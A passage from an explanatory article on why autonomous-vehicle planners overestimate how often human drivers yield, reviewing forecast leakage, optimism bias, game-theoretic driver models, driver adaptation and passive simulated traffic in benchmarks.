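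*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) showed in a simulation how such a forecast can endanger a car. A human-driven car and a robot car each start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross, the human car at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The simulation moves the human car by a standard formula for human driving, and gives priority to whichever car would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed. At the start the human car has priority, because it would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot car in 3 seconds. The robot car plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

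Tang and colleagues computed two forecasts of the human car's next two seconds. For the interventional forecast, they had the robot carry out its plan many times in simulation. For the conditional forecast, they weighted those simulated runs by how likely a human driver in the robot's place would have been to drive as it did, given what the other car was doing. Few people accelerate hard towards a crossing unless the other car is dropping back, so the runs in which the other car yields get most of the weight.

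The conditional forecast showed the human car always yielding and the two cars never colliding. When the robot carried out the plan, the human car sometimes kept going, and a collision was possible. Even when it did yield, it began to brake much later than forecast. If the human car holds its speed, the robot gains priority only after 0.75 seconds, when the human car has 9 metres left, so the human driver has no reason to brake before then. The conditional forecast has the driver braking earlier, as if they already knew the robot's plan.

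The cause here differs slightly from the hidden wave in the worked example. In recorded traffic, a driver's action two seconds from now is partly a response to what the other driver does one second from now. A model that receives the first driver's full two-second trajectory can therefore infer the other driver's action from the first driver's response. When a planner supplies the trajectory, this inference fails, because the robot will accelerate whether or not anyone has dropped back.

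### Measuring the leak

Tang and colleagues then looked for the same leak in Trajectron++, a leading forecasting network of the time, using the public driving dataset nuScenes. The network forecasts six seconds ahead. They divided the car's own future trajectory into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other people's first two seconds. The car's motion after two seconds cannot influence what anyone does before then, so if the later parts improve the forecast, the network is using information from the future.

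To share out the improvement they used Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets credit for what they add to a team, averaged over all the teams they could join. For three parts the formula is

φ_j = Σ_S [ν(S ∪ {j}) − ν(S)] / (3 · C(2, |S|))

where S runs over the sets of parts that leave out part j, C(2, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size, and ν(S) is the accuracy of the forecast when the network receives the true trajectory for the parts in S. A second network, which forecasts the car's own movement, fills in the others with guesses.

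Trajectron++ receives the car's future trajectory in several forms. One is a summary of the whole trajectory, which affects the forecast from its first moment. Tang and colleagues compared the original network with a version that lacks this summary. The table gives the reduction in average position error over the first two seconds.

| Part of the car's trajectory | Original network | Without the summary |
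|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0148 | 0.0053 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |

In the original network, nearly two-fifths of the benefit came from parts of the trajectory that could not yet have influenced anyone. The benefit is very small on average, but for the later parts its spread across cases is about nine times the average. This fits Tang and colleagues' view that the bias would show mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small share of traffic. They did not connect either network to a planner, so the experiment shows that the leak exists in a real forecasting network but not how often it would cause a bad manoeuvre.

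### Why accuracy scores favour the leaky model

A developer who compared the two networks by accuracy could easily choose the wrong one. On a score based on the probability each network assigned to the true trajectory, the original did 13.4% better than a network that isn't given the car's future, while the version without the leak did only 4.8% better. The average distance error fell by 6.9% for both, and the distance error at the final position fell slightly more without the leak.

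The likelihood score favours the leaky network because every recorded driver was reacting to the others. The recordings therefore follow the conditional distribution, and a model of that distribution will fit them best. A common penalty for probability forecasts is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Over the 59 recorded cases of going in the worked example, a model that predicts a 97% chance of a yield gets a penalty of 0.15. The model the planner needs, which predicts 60%, gets a much worse 0.52.

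Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, found the same pattern in a newer forecasting model from Waymo. They tested the model with no information about the other vehicle's future, with that vehicle's movements only up to the moment being forecast, and with its whole future. Their main accuracy score was 3.7% better in the second test than in the first, and 8.2% better in the third. But they attribute the larger gain mostly to forecasts that would be "nonsensical" as reactions.

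Seff and colleagues give the example of an automated car that has stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the car behind moves forward, the one in front has nearly always moved first. A model that is given the automated car's whole plan to drive forward therefore predicts that the car in front will move out of the way. The plan looks safe, but following it causes a rear-end collision. Seff and colleagues say the earlier model of Tolstaya and colleagues may make this mistake.

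Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks compare accuracy only among models whose Shapley values for later parts of the trajectory fall below a small threshold. They call this a basic requirement, since a planner can query a model with any trajectory, and a model without the leak may still be inaccurate for unusual ones. They also recommend a separate detector for plans unlike the training data.

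### Do current predictors avoid the fault?

Many current predictors avoid leaking information from the future into their forecasts. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), planners usually get a separate forecast for each candidate trajectory. Whether the leak occurs depends on how much of that trajectory the forecast uses at each moment.

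MotionLM forecasts half a second at a time. To query it about a plan, the software fixes the car's movements, forecasts where everyone else will be at the next step from what all vehicles have done so far, and repeats. Nobody can brake in the forecast for something the car hasn't done yet. Several recent systems use the same order:

- Distelzweig and colleagues use a predictor of this type called SMART, and overwrite its forecast of their own car with the planned movement after every step.
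- Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, also use SMART, and let each step depend only on the car's earlier positions.
- Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, run a small traffic simulation in which a learned driver controls each surrounding vehicle and reacts to where the others were a step earlier.

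*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) describes a related requirement called causal consistency. If two plans for the car are identical for the first two seconds, the forecasts of other people's behaviour must also be identical for those two seconds. According to the paper, a predictor that works in several stages can break this rule unless its designers take care.

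Other designs generate the car's plan and everybody else's movements together. *JPPD* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, which starts from random trajectories and refines them in many small steps, so that the futures "co-evolve". A modelled pedestrian may then make way for a move that the car has not begun, depending on which parts of the trajectories can influence each other in the network. Distelzweig and colleagues also object that joint prediction and planning assumes all vehicles share one driving objective. Under that assumption, the other drivers in the model will naturally let the car in.

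Forecasting step by step doesn't solve the problem of the hidden wave. Suppose a step-by-step model is trained on the 100 encounters above. Before the car moves, the model correctly gives a 60% chance of a yield. Once the plan has the car pulling out, the model treats that movement as evidence about the other driver, and its forecast rises to 97% at the next step, because people who pulled out in the training data had usually seen a reason to. The planner evaluates the whole sequence before the car moves, so it again rates pulling out as safe. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say their method approximates an intervention only if no unobserved factor influences both drivers, and they don't claim that it learns causal relationships.

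Results from Mustafa and colleagues suggest that planners can still be too optimistic in practice. They simulated a car joining a main road from a slip road while another vehicle approached, in 20 runs with drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Three planners that used forecasts dependent on the car's plan collided in 25%, 20% and 15% of runs. They say these planners overestimated the chance that the approaching vehicle would yield. A planner whose forecasts ignored the plan collided in 10% of runs, and Mustafa and colleagues' own method, which weighs several possible responses to each plan, never collided.

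All five planners used SMART, so the leak from the future can't explain the difference. But the samples are small, and no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. In a left-turn scenario, the three planners collided in 5% to 10% of runs, compared with 5% for the one that ignored the plan. The test also can't show whether the overconfidence came from hidden cues in the training data, from the way the planners used the forecasts, or from simulated drivers who behave differently from the recorded ones.

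### Trying several actions from the same situation

The direct way to learn what happens when a car goes regardless of whether others yield is to have it do so many times and record the results. Nobody can do this freely on a public road. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) did it in a driving simulator for *BranchDrive*. They drove a route once with an expert controller, then replayed it up to a chosen moment and had the car do something else for 2.5 seconds, such as brake, accelerate or steer to one side. The dataset covers 606 situations, each with the expert's action and 12 alternatives, whereas ordinary recordings contain only one action and one outcome per situation.

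A model trained on this data chose better among the 13 actions than a rule that ignores the situation. Its regret, which measures how far the chosen action falls short of the best one, was 0.15, compared with 0.27 for the rule. But when Khanzada and colleagues added a safety check on the distance to other road users, it rejected every alternative to the expert's action. They also say that the dataset doesn't establish exact causal effects, because a replayed route may differ slightly from the original. The other drivers are simulated too, which is a bigger limitation for studying yielding. The data can show how simulated drivers respond to a car that pushes in, but finding out whether people respond the same way requires evidence from real drivers.

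### Recordings without crashes

Recordings can also mislead because they contain so few crashes. In the worked example, two of the 59 drivers who went did not get a yield. If those two encounters were missing from the data, the model would predict a yield every time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that this happens to models that generate video of the road ahead, because the drivers who collect the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash.

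The paper tested two such models, Vista and GEM, on 100 scenes from real accidents. Each model received an image from shortly before the crash and the path the camera car followed. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. Often the generated car left its given path and slowed down, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and in one scene a crossing van vanished.

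A new model trained on a roughly even mixture of accident footage and ordinary driving generated the collision in 86% of scenes. It also generated collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for the other two models, but in no more than 1% of clips from ordinary driving data. Part of its advantage may come from training on footage from the same collection as the accident scenes in the test.

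The optimism also affected the choice of plan. The researchers placed a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, moved it across the path of a research van, and had each model compare braking with driving on. A human drove the van, so the models' choices had no effect on it. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's video led to a choice to brake in only 30% of cases, while the new model chose to brake every time. Before the crossing, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily in 10% of cases and Vista in none. There were only six trials, and neither model had trained on footage from the van.

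Qu and colleagues simulate failures and also constrain their estimate of collision risk to be monotonic in braking, meaning that it can only move one way as the car brakes harder. People brake when they are in danger, so a model trained without this constraint could learn from recordings that braking is itself dangerous.

### When the search picks the lucky outcome

A planner can also be too optimistic when its model is correct. Mustafa and colleagues compared their planner with four others, one of which used only the most likely response to each plan. Given an accurate 60% forecast of a yield, such a planner would treat the yield as certain, leave out the 40% chance of a collision, and score going at +1.

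Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied a stronger version of this mistake in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. Optimism bias is a planner's tendency to assume that events outside its control will turn out in its favour. It arises in systems that treat driving like text, where a network learns to continue a sequence of the car's actions, the resulting situations and the rewards. A search for the best sequence chooses the situations as well as the actions, even though the car controls only the actions.

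Their smallest example has five states. From the start, the first action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second leads to 6 or 4. The first is worth 0 on average and the second 5. A search for the sequence with the highest reward finds the one where the first action happens to earn 10, and chooses that action. A different method, called Decision Transformer, asks the network which action usually comes before a chosen total reward. If the user asks for 10, only the first action has ever produced it. Both methods choose badly even if the network has learned every probability correctly. In symbols, the search computes the maximum over actions and outcomes together,

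max_a max_o R(a, o)

when it should find the action with the best average, max_a Σ_o P(o | a) R(a, o).

Villaflor and colleagues then simulated a car following another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop before the 70-metre mark, and half the time it speeds up and drives away. The following car can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 points in a crash. The training data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness and included some crashes, so a lack of crashes in the data cannot explain the results.

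| Method | Trials without a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest reward in the data | 50% | 28.5 |
| Decision Transformer, reward tuned by hand | 100% | 73.4 |
| Search over sequences, default settings | 100% | 58.8 |
| Search over sequences, more aggressive | 91.7% | 67.3 |
| Imitation of the recorded driving | 100% | 58.0 |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 100% | 78.5 |

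When given a target of the highest reward in the data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. A lower target removed the crashes, but the right target was hard to guess beforehand. The more aggressive search also crashed sometimes, because it picked the sequence in which both cars continued at full speed.

Their own method trains two networks, one for the car's behaviour and one for everything else. Each has a few switches with two settings, which come to stand for different styles of driving or different things that traffic might do. With at most four switches per network, there are up to 16 behaviours for the car and 16 for the world, and so no more than 256 combinations. The planner predicts the total reward R_ij for every behaviour i of the car and every behaviour j of the world, and selects

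max_i min_j R_ij

The planner chooses the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. The car carries out that behaviour's first action and then repeats the calculation. In the five-state example, the worst outcomes are −10 and 4, so the planner takes the second action.

The advantage was less clear in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. On routes through an unfamiliar town with dense traffic, the max-min method completed 96.3% of trips, against 89.0% for the search over sequences and 92.0% for Decision Transformer when asked for the highest reward. But Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions cautiously and doesn't search through a model, completed 99.0% and drove faster. On a harder set of routes, the max-min method scored 68.5 and Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned reward scored 70.4. Asking for the highest reward didn't cause more collisions on those routes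 (1.7 per kilometre, against 1.9 for the max-min method), although the collision rate varied a lot between training runs. So the bias is easy to produce in a test designed for it, but these results don't show that it dominates in more varied traffic.

The max-min search also helps a planner that learns from recorded traffic, because it pairs every behaviour of the car with every behaviour of the world, including pairs that recorded drivers avoided. At the junction in the worked example, the search would evaluate pulling out in front of a driver who does not yield. The planner would then wait, provided the model predicts the collision. The recordings contain 40 drivers who did not yield, so the model can learn how they behave. But somebody pulled out in front of only two of them, and without footage of those two encounters the model has no example of what happens next.

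## What happens when real drivers differ from the modelled driver?

A developer can make a human response model less dependent on recordings by building in assumptions about how people decide. The influence-aware planner from 2016 assumes that drivers pursue a reward, so it can predict a response to a manoeuvre that never occurs in the data. But it also has to make three assumptions that can each fail with real drivers: that the other driver knows what the car is about to do, that the planner has the right reward for that driver, and that the driver will respond the same way every time.

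### A driver who knows the car's plan

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) call the modelled driver in the 2016 planner a pure follower, because she takes the car's whole short plan as fixed. They point out that this reverses the roles in planners that treat people as moving obstacles, where the car adapts to trajectories it cannot change. The modelled driver instead adapts to the car's plan, and starts before the car has done anything. This is hardly realistic except over very short periods, because nobody can tell from a car's present movement exactly what it will do in two seconds.

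Fisac and colleagues relaxed the assumption by splitting the planning into two levels. The upper level looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, with a simplified description of how the two cars move. At each step the modelled driver reacts to the current positions and speeds and to the car's current action, but knows nothing about its later actions. The software solves this game backwards from the last step and obtains a value V_A for each situation, which estimates how well the car can do from there. The lower level plans steering and acceleration in detail for the next half second, and adds the value of the situation in which the plan ends:

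R_A = Σ r_A(x_t, u_A, u_H) + V_A(situation at the end of the plan)

The lower level still assumes that the driver knows the plan, but only for half a second.

They tested this on a simulated two-lane motorway, where the automated car had a slightly higher target speed than the human driver and a preference for being ahead. With the lower level alone, the car accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With both levels, it changed lanes, passed at almost 40 m/s and moved back in.

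The improvement might have come from looking further ahead, so Fisac and colleagues also tested the lower level on its own with a two-second horizon, starting its search from several different trajectories. It still failed. When the human driver knew the plan, she sped up to keep clear of the car behind, which never got past. When she held a slow 24 m/s, the car had to brake abruptly to avoid hitting her. At every step, the planner predicted that she would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second, as a driver might if she knew that a faster car was coming, but she never did. Replanning therefore doesn't necessarily correct a bad forecast, because a planner can repeat the mistake at every update. This is one possible explanation for the bus collision.

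The upper level handled failed predictions better. In one version, the car first closed up behind the human because the game's solution gave her an incentive to move over. If she stayed where she was, changing lanes became the car's better option, and it overtook her. The plan therefore didn't depend on the tailgating working, though tailgating people to make them move is still objectionable.

The outcome also depended on the influence term, the part of the gradient that relies on changing the driver's response. Fisac and colleagues left this term out of their main tests, in which the two-level planner overtook the human and then merged in front of her. When they included it, the car tried to merge before it had passed her, and the cars collided. The term had no effect in some other situations.

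They take this as evidence that the pure-follower assumption makes a car overconfident. The comparison shows that the influence term caused the collision, but the reason is less clear. All the human drivers in the study were simulated, and they could accurately predict the car's next half second, which is as far ahead as the lower level planned. The driver in the collision therefore knew what the planner assumed she knew. A different mismatch may have contributed to the collision: the modelled driver also weighed the long-term value of her position, whereas the simulated driver used a simpler, short-range optimisation.

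The planner's confidence in its model mattered too. The upper level doesn't assume that the driver always picks the best action. It gives each action a probability that rises with its value to her:

P(a_H | s, a_A) ∝ exp(β · Q_H(s, a_A, a_H))

Q_H measures how good action a_H is for the driver, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably she chooses good actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. Suppose her only options are to yield or not, and yielding is worth 3 points more to her. The model then predicts a yield with 95% probability at β = 1, but only 71% at β = 0.3. At the junction in the previous section, where pulling out is worthwhile only if at least 91% of drivers yield, the car would pull out at β = 1 and wait at β = 0.3. Fisac and colleagues saw the same switch in their overtaking scenario, where the car overtook at β = 1 and stayed behind at values below 0.3. They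 set β in advance, but a planner can also estimate it while driving, as a later section describes.

A planner also has to decide who is leading. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows either party to be the leader or the follower, and notes that both may try to lead at once. In its model, a leader assumes the other party is a follower, so two leaders approaching the same gap will each predict that the other gives way. Other planners fix the roles. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a binary setting determines whether the car leads. If the follower has several equally good responses, the controller assumes the one that suits the leader best. This is a small case of optimism bias, because an indifferent real driver has no reason to pick the response that helps the car.

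### A driver who wants something slightly different

A driver who knows the plan may still want something other than what the model says. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, asked how large this difference has to be before the car becomes unsafe. Let R_H be the learned reward and R_H† the driver's true one. They assume that the two never differ by more than δ:

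|R_H(x, u_R, u_H) − R_H†(x, u_R, u_H)| < δ for all x, u_R and u_H

The true reward may take any form within this bound, including one that depends on things the developers never thought of. The method holds the car's chosen plan u_R* fixed. It then looks for the worst thing that a driver with such a reward might do, judged by the car's own reward R_R. Searching through all possible rewards would be hopeless, but Sadigh and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to a much simpler one:

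minimise R_R(x, u_R*, u_H) over u_H, subject to R_H(x, u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H* is the learned reward of the response that the model predicts. The search therefore covers every response that the learned reward rates within 2δ of the best.

The factor of 2 appears because the proof compares two responses. Under the true reward, the driver's chosen response scores at least as high as the predicted one. Switching to the learned reward can change each score by up to δ, so the driver's response can score at most 2δ below the predicted one. Conversely, any response within 2δ of the best under the learned reward becomes the best if we add δ to its reward and subtract δ from the reward of every other response. A driver with this changed reward is within the bound and would choose that response.

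Sadigh and colleagues applied the search to two simulated manoeuvres that were safe if the driver behaved exactly as predicted. A collision became possible at δ = 0.11 in a lane change and at δ = 0.025 at an intersection. A response that led to a crash at the intersection therefore scored only about 0.05 below the best one under the learned reward. These values are in units of reward, which don't translate directly into metres or seconds, so they are informative only when compared with the size of the model's actual errors.

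Sadigh and colleagues estimated the errors in the learned reward by asking a person to compare 100 pairs of trajectories. Suppose the learned reward rates trajectory A 0.3 higher than B. If the person prefers B, the model must overrate A relative to B by at least 0.3. If the person prefers A, any such overrating is less than 0.3. Combining the answers gives an estimated distribution of the errors, from which they chose δ = 0.1. At that level, the intersection manoeuvre fails and the lane change narrowly passes.

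This guarantee is weaker for the lane change than it may seem. The theorem needs the bound to hold for every trajectory, but δ was chosen so that only a certain share of the errors would fall within it. The paper gives this confidence level as 0.74, using a symbol that elsewhere stands for the tolerated error. Even if 0.74 is the confidence level, 26% of the differences between errors would exceed the limit of 2δ. The paper also concedes that people's preferences between trajectories may differ from how they drive.

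The search finds the worst driver within the bound, but it does not estimate how common such drivers are. It is still useful before a car goes on the road, because it can reveal a plan that depends on a precise forecast.

### Wrong models that plan well

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a planner can do well with a badly wrong model. In the paper's simulation, a robot car drives in the middle of three lanes with a human driver behind it. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The robot does best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who then slows down to make room.

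They compared two ways of predicting the human's movements. One was a rational-driver model like the one in the 2016 planner. The other was a black-box model, a neural network that learned from examples with no assumptions about motives. They first trained both models on a human driving alone.

The rational-driver model worked almost immediately because it assumes that people avoid collisions, so it predicted that the human would slow down for a merging car. The neural network's training data contained no reactions to other cars. It predicted that the robot's plan would hardly affect the human, so the robot waited and merged behind. More data from a robot driving steadily near the human didn't help. Data from the robot's own attempts didn't help either, because the robot never tried to merge in front and so the data never included the human's response. The network matched the rational-driver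 model only after Swamy and colleagues added examples of the best possible robot behaviour, and it needed about ten times as much data.

This is the opposite of model exploitation, since the planner underrated merging. When a robot learns from its own driving, the planner tries manoeuvres that the model overrates, and the bad results enter the data. But it avoids manoeuvres that the model underrates, so those errors can last indefinitely. On a public road, correcting an overrated manoeuvre this way means testing it on other people.

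Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human in eight ways to break the rational-driver assumptions. Some changes affected how the human planned. For example, one driver couldn't see cars in their blind spots, and another looked only one step ahead. Other changes affected what the human wanted or how they reacted. One nervous driver stopped dead whenever another car came close behind. The change that made the driver most hostile reversed their desire to avoid the robot, so they tried to stay in front of it.

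The rational-driver model still did better at first in every plotted case. With enough data, the neural network caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the rational-driver model's predictions remained imperfect. Some of the changes made the human slower, which made merging easier.

With the aggressive driver, the planner's forecast error and its short horizon cancelled out. The rational-driver model predicted that the human would slow down more than they did, so the planner chose to merge. With a correct forecast, merging would not have been the best choice over the five steps the planner looked ahead, but it earned more reward than waiting over the whole drive. This is still model exploitation by the substitution test from the first section, since the planner merged only because its forecast was too optimistic.

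Relying on this would be a mistake. Swamy and colleagues warn that in other environments the two errors could reinforce each other, and they expect black-box models to perform better on average given enough suitable data. They measured the car's total reward, which counts progress as well as safety, and "the right decision" here was to merge aggressively in front of a driver who wanted to stay ahead.

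The choice of test also matters. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached a human from behind to try to get them to move out of its lane. Swamy and colleagues realised that most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan, because they also had the human moving out of the lane. Even random predictions would have worked about as well as accurate ones. They designed the merging task so that influence on the human would matter more. A good result from an influence-aware planner is therefore weak evidence for its human model unless a bad model would have failed the same test.

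*When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) proves mathematically that a wrong model can beat the true one when a planner replans. In one of its examples, a leader announces a five-step plan, a follower responds to it, and after three steps the leader makes a new plan. The leader's total cost was 1,493.9 with the true model of the follower and 1,390.6, about 7% lower, with a particular wrong model. The true model gives the best plan only if the leader carries it out to the end. This leader abandons the plan after three steps, so another model can happen to produce better opening moves.

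In simulations of two agents avoiding a collision, a wrong model sometimes gave the lowest cost, but such cases were exceptions. On average, the true model came closest to the best result, and the wrong models gave much higher costs.

Swamy's results are consistent with the finding that a small departure can cause a crash. Sadigh and colleagues held the car's plan fixed and searched for the most harmful response. In the merging study, the robot replanned at every step and met drivers who weren't designed to exploit its plan. A driver who wants something very different from the modelled driver may happen to leave a gap, and one who fits the model almost perfectly may close it at the wrong moment. A driver's average distance from the model is therefore a poor predictor of whether a plan is safe.

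### Drivers who learn what the car will do

A model can also start out right and become wrong because people get used to the car. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun et al., 2022) tested this by having people interact with the same automated car repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) reports the same experiment in more detail and adds a planner that accounts for this adaptation.

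Forty-five people took part online and ten in person. Each person encountered the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Online participants watched the start of an encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. In-person participants drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and could see their score throughout.

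The car used the same kind of planner as in 2016 and treated each encounter as a new game. Its reward was

r_R = −(human's speed) − 10 if there is a collision

so it had no goal except to slow people down without crashing. Its human model assumed that people were trying to maximise the score on the screen, which took off 100 for a collision. The modelled driver therefore had much more to lose from a crash than the car did, and would usually give way.

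People gave way at first, but less so as the experiment went on. Online participants chose to pass significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248), where people had rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001), and this held in all three settings. That p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test combines three comparisons from each of only ten people.

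Adaptation is the most likely explanation. The car's model used the same score that participants saw, so it was unlikely to be badly wrong about what they wanted. If the model had been badly wrong, the car should have struggled from the first encounter. The in-person drivers had also practised without the car until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so they were probably not just getting better at the simulator.

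As people gained experience, they presumably became better at predicting the car, and so more like the modelled driver, who knows its plan. Yet they yielded less. Knowing what the car was about to do let them act first, for example by speeding up before it could cut in. The model was wrong to assume that a driver who knows the car's plan will treat it as fixed.

The experiment probably exaggerates how fast this would happen in traffic, because participants met the same car many times in quick succession and it was working directly against them. A car that merges only when it needs to gives other drivers less reason to outmanoeuvre it. But a large fleet running the same software would give regular commuters plenty of practice.

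Other studies suggest that drivers' behaviour depends on the automated vehicles around them. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a driving simulator responded significantly differently to a car that yields, one that does not, and one that reacts to them. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people follow other vehicles more closely after driving near platoons with short gaps. A developer who makes a planner more assertive may therefore also change the behaviour that the planner's human model describes. Recordings from before the change would not contain this distribution shift, which the car itself causes.

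### Modelling the adaptation

Sagheb and colleagues replaced the fixed human model with one that changes at two speeds:

a_H(t) = π_H(s(t), z(t))

z(t+1) = g_s(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), z(t), φ(t))

φ(t+1) = g_l(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), φ(t))

Here, s is the situation on the road, and a_R and a_H are the car's and the human's actions. The human's current strategy z might be to drive defensively. The rules φ describe how the human changes strategy, for example by slowing down whenever the car merges. A fixed model keeps these rules constant. In the new model they can change too, so a driver who has been cut off several times may start accelerating instead.

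The car can't observe z or φ, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible value and updates it from what the driver does. It then looks for actions that earn the most reward over the whole series of encounters. A merge that works now may be a bad choice if it makes the driver more aggressive later. The 2016 planner is a special case in which φ plays no role and z is the car's plan.

In a simulation with 100 encounters per driver, the new planner slowed drivers down more than the fixed planner did and had fewer collisions. Each simulated driver followed the car's lead at first, started to lead if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. The planner had no advance information about which role a driver would take, but its model included only those two roles. Real drivers may adapt in ways the model doesn't include.

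The planner also did well with 20 real people in a driving simulator. Each person had 30 highway encounters and 30 intersection encounters with each of the new planner, the fixed planner, and the fixed planner with random noise added to the car's actions. The new planner held people back significantly more than the other two in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway. Participants found it the hardest of the three to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

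Unpredictability may be a large part of why it worked. In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues had already proposed making robots harder to predict on purpose. They added a bonus to the robot's reward for keeping people uncertain about its goals:

R_R = Σ r_R + λ · (human's uncertainty about the robot's reward)

They tested this with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks across a room. A predictable drone always gave way once a person came within a certain distance. The other drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Eleven people crossed paths with each drone 25 times, and the predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away from them. It also backed away more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, as we would expect if people were adapting to it, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

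One objection to making a car unpredictable is that people need to predict it to drive safely around it. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured the downsides of unpredictability. Thirty people drove a simulated car while an automated car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three planners. One planner was predictable and accommodating, one was deliberately unpredictable, and one switched between these styles. The switching planner became unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield. Participants rated each planner on a scale from 1 to 7.

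| Planner | Median trust | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and accommodating | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberately unpredictable | 2 | 2 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 |

People took advantage of the accommodating car and held it up more as the encounters went on. The switching car was about as effective as the unpredictable one at getting people to yield, and they trusted it somewhat more. Mun and colleagues also tested the switching strategy on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in front of a human-driven one over ten encounters.

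It is hard to tell from these ratings and merges whether people exploited the first car because it was predictable or because it gave way. In a separate simulation, Mun and colleagues tested a car that was predictable but assertive, and it held the simulated driver back no better than one that gave way. They conclude that predictability is what matters, but the result follows largely from how they programmed the simulated driver, which became aggressive whenever the car stayed predictable for long enough. A real driver who can predict that a car will not give way might well yield to it.

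A planner that tries to shape people's future behaviour also relies on more predictions that could be too favourable, some of which are hard to check. Mun and colleagues had no direct measure of how participants' beliefs about the car changed from moment to moment. They compared the software's estimates of these beliefs with values they calculated afterwards from the participants' driving, but both methods used much the same assumed link between belief and driving. The two agreed closely, which shows that the software can track what its own model implies about a driver, even if the model is wrong.

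## Does this happen in realistic testing and on public roads?

Developers usually test a planner in simulation before it goes on the road. They prefer closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next, because a fixed recording can't show how anyone would have reacted to the planner. But a closed-loop simulator needs its own model of human response to move the other vehicles. If these simulated drivers give way too readily, a planner can earn a high score by pushing in.

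### Simulated drivers who always brake

The nuPlan benchmark draws on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving and lets a planner drive for 15 seconds in each scenario. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), the other vehicles can replay their recorded movements whatever the planner does, follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), or follow the predictions of SMART, the forecasting network that several planners in the earlier sections use.

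Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published IDM in 2000 as a model of traffic congestion. It calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s₀ is the gap they keep in standing traffic, T is their preferred time gap, a is their maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable braking rate. The driver wants a gap of s* and brakes whenever the actual gap is smaller.

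Suppose a driver is travelling at their desired speed of 15 m/s on a clear road, with s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds and a = 1 m/s². A car from the next lane cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed. The driver wants a gap of 24.5 metres, so the formula makes them brake very hard, at 6 m/s². They did not react at all a moment earlier, while the car was still in its own lane.

The formula makes the driver yield to any car that gets into the lane, so in the notation used earlier, P(yield | do(go)) is 1 for any such car. A planner that developers tune by trial and error in this traffic can therefore learn that cutting in works. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, warn that planners can exploit this passivity in benchmarks.

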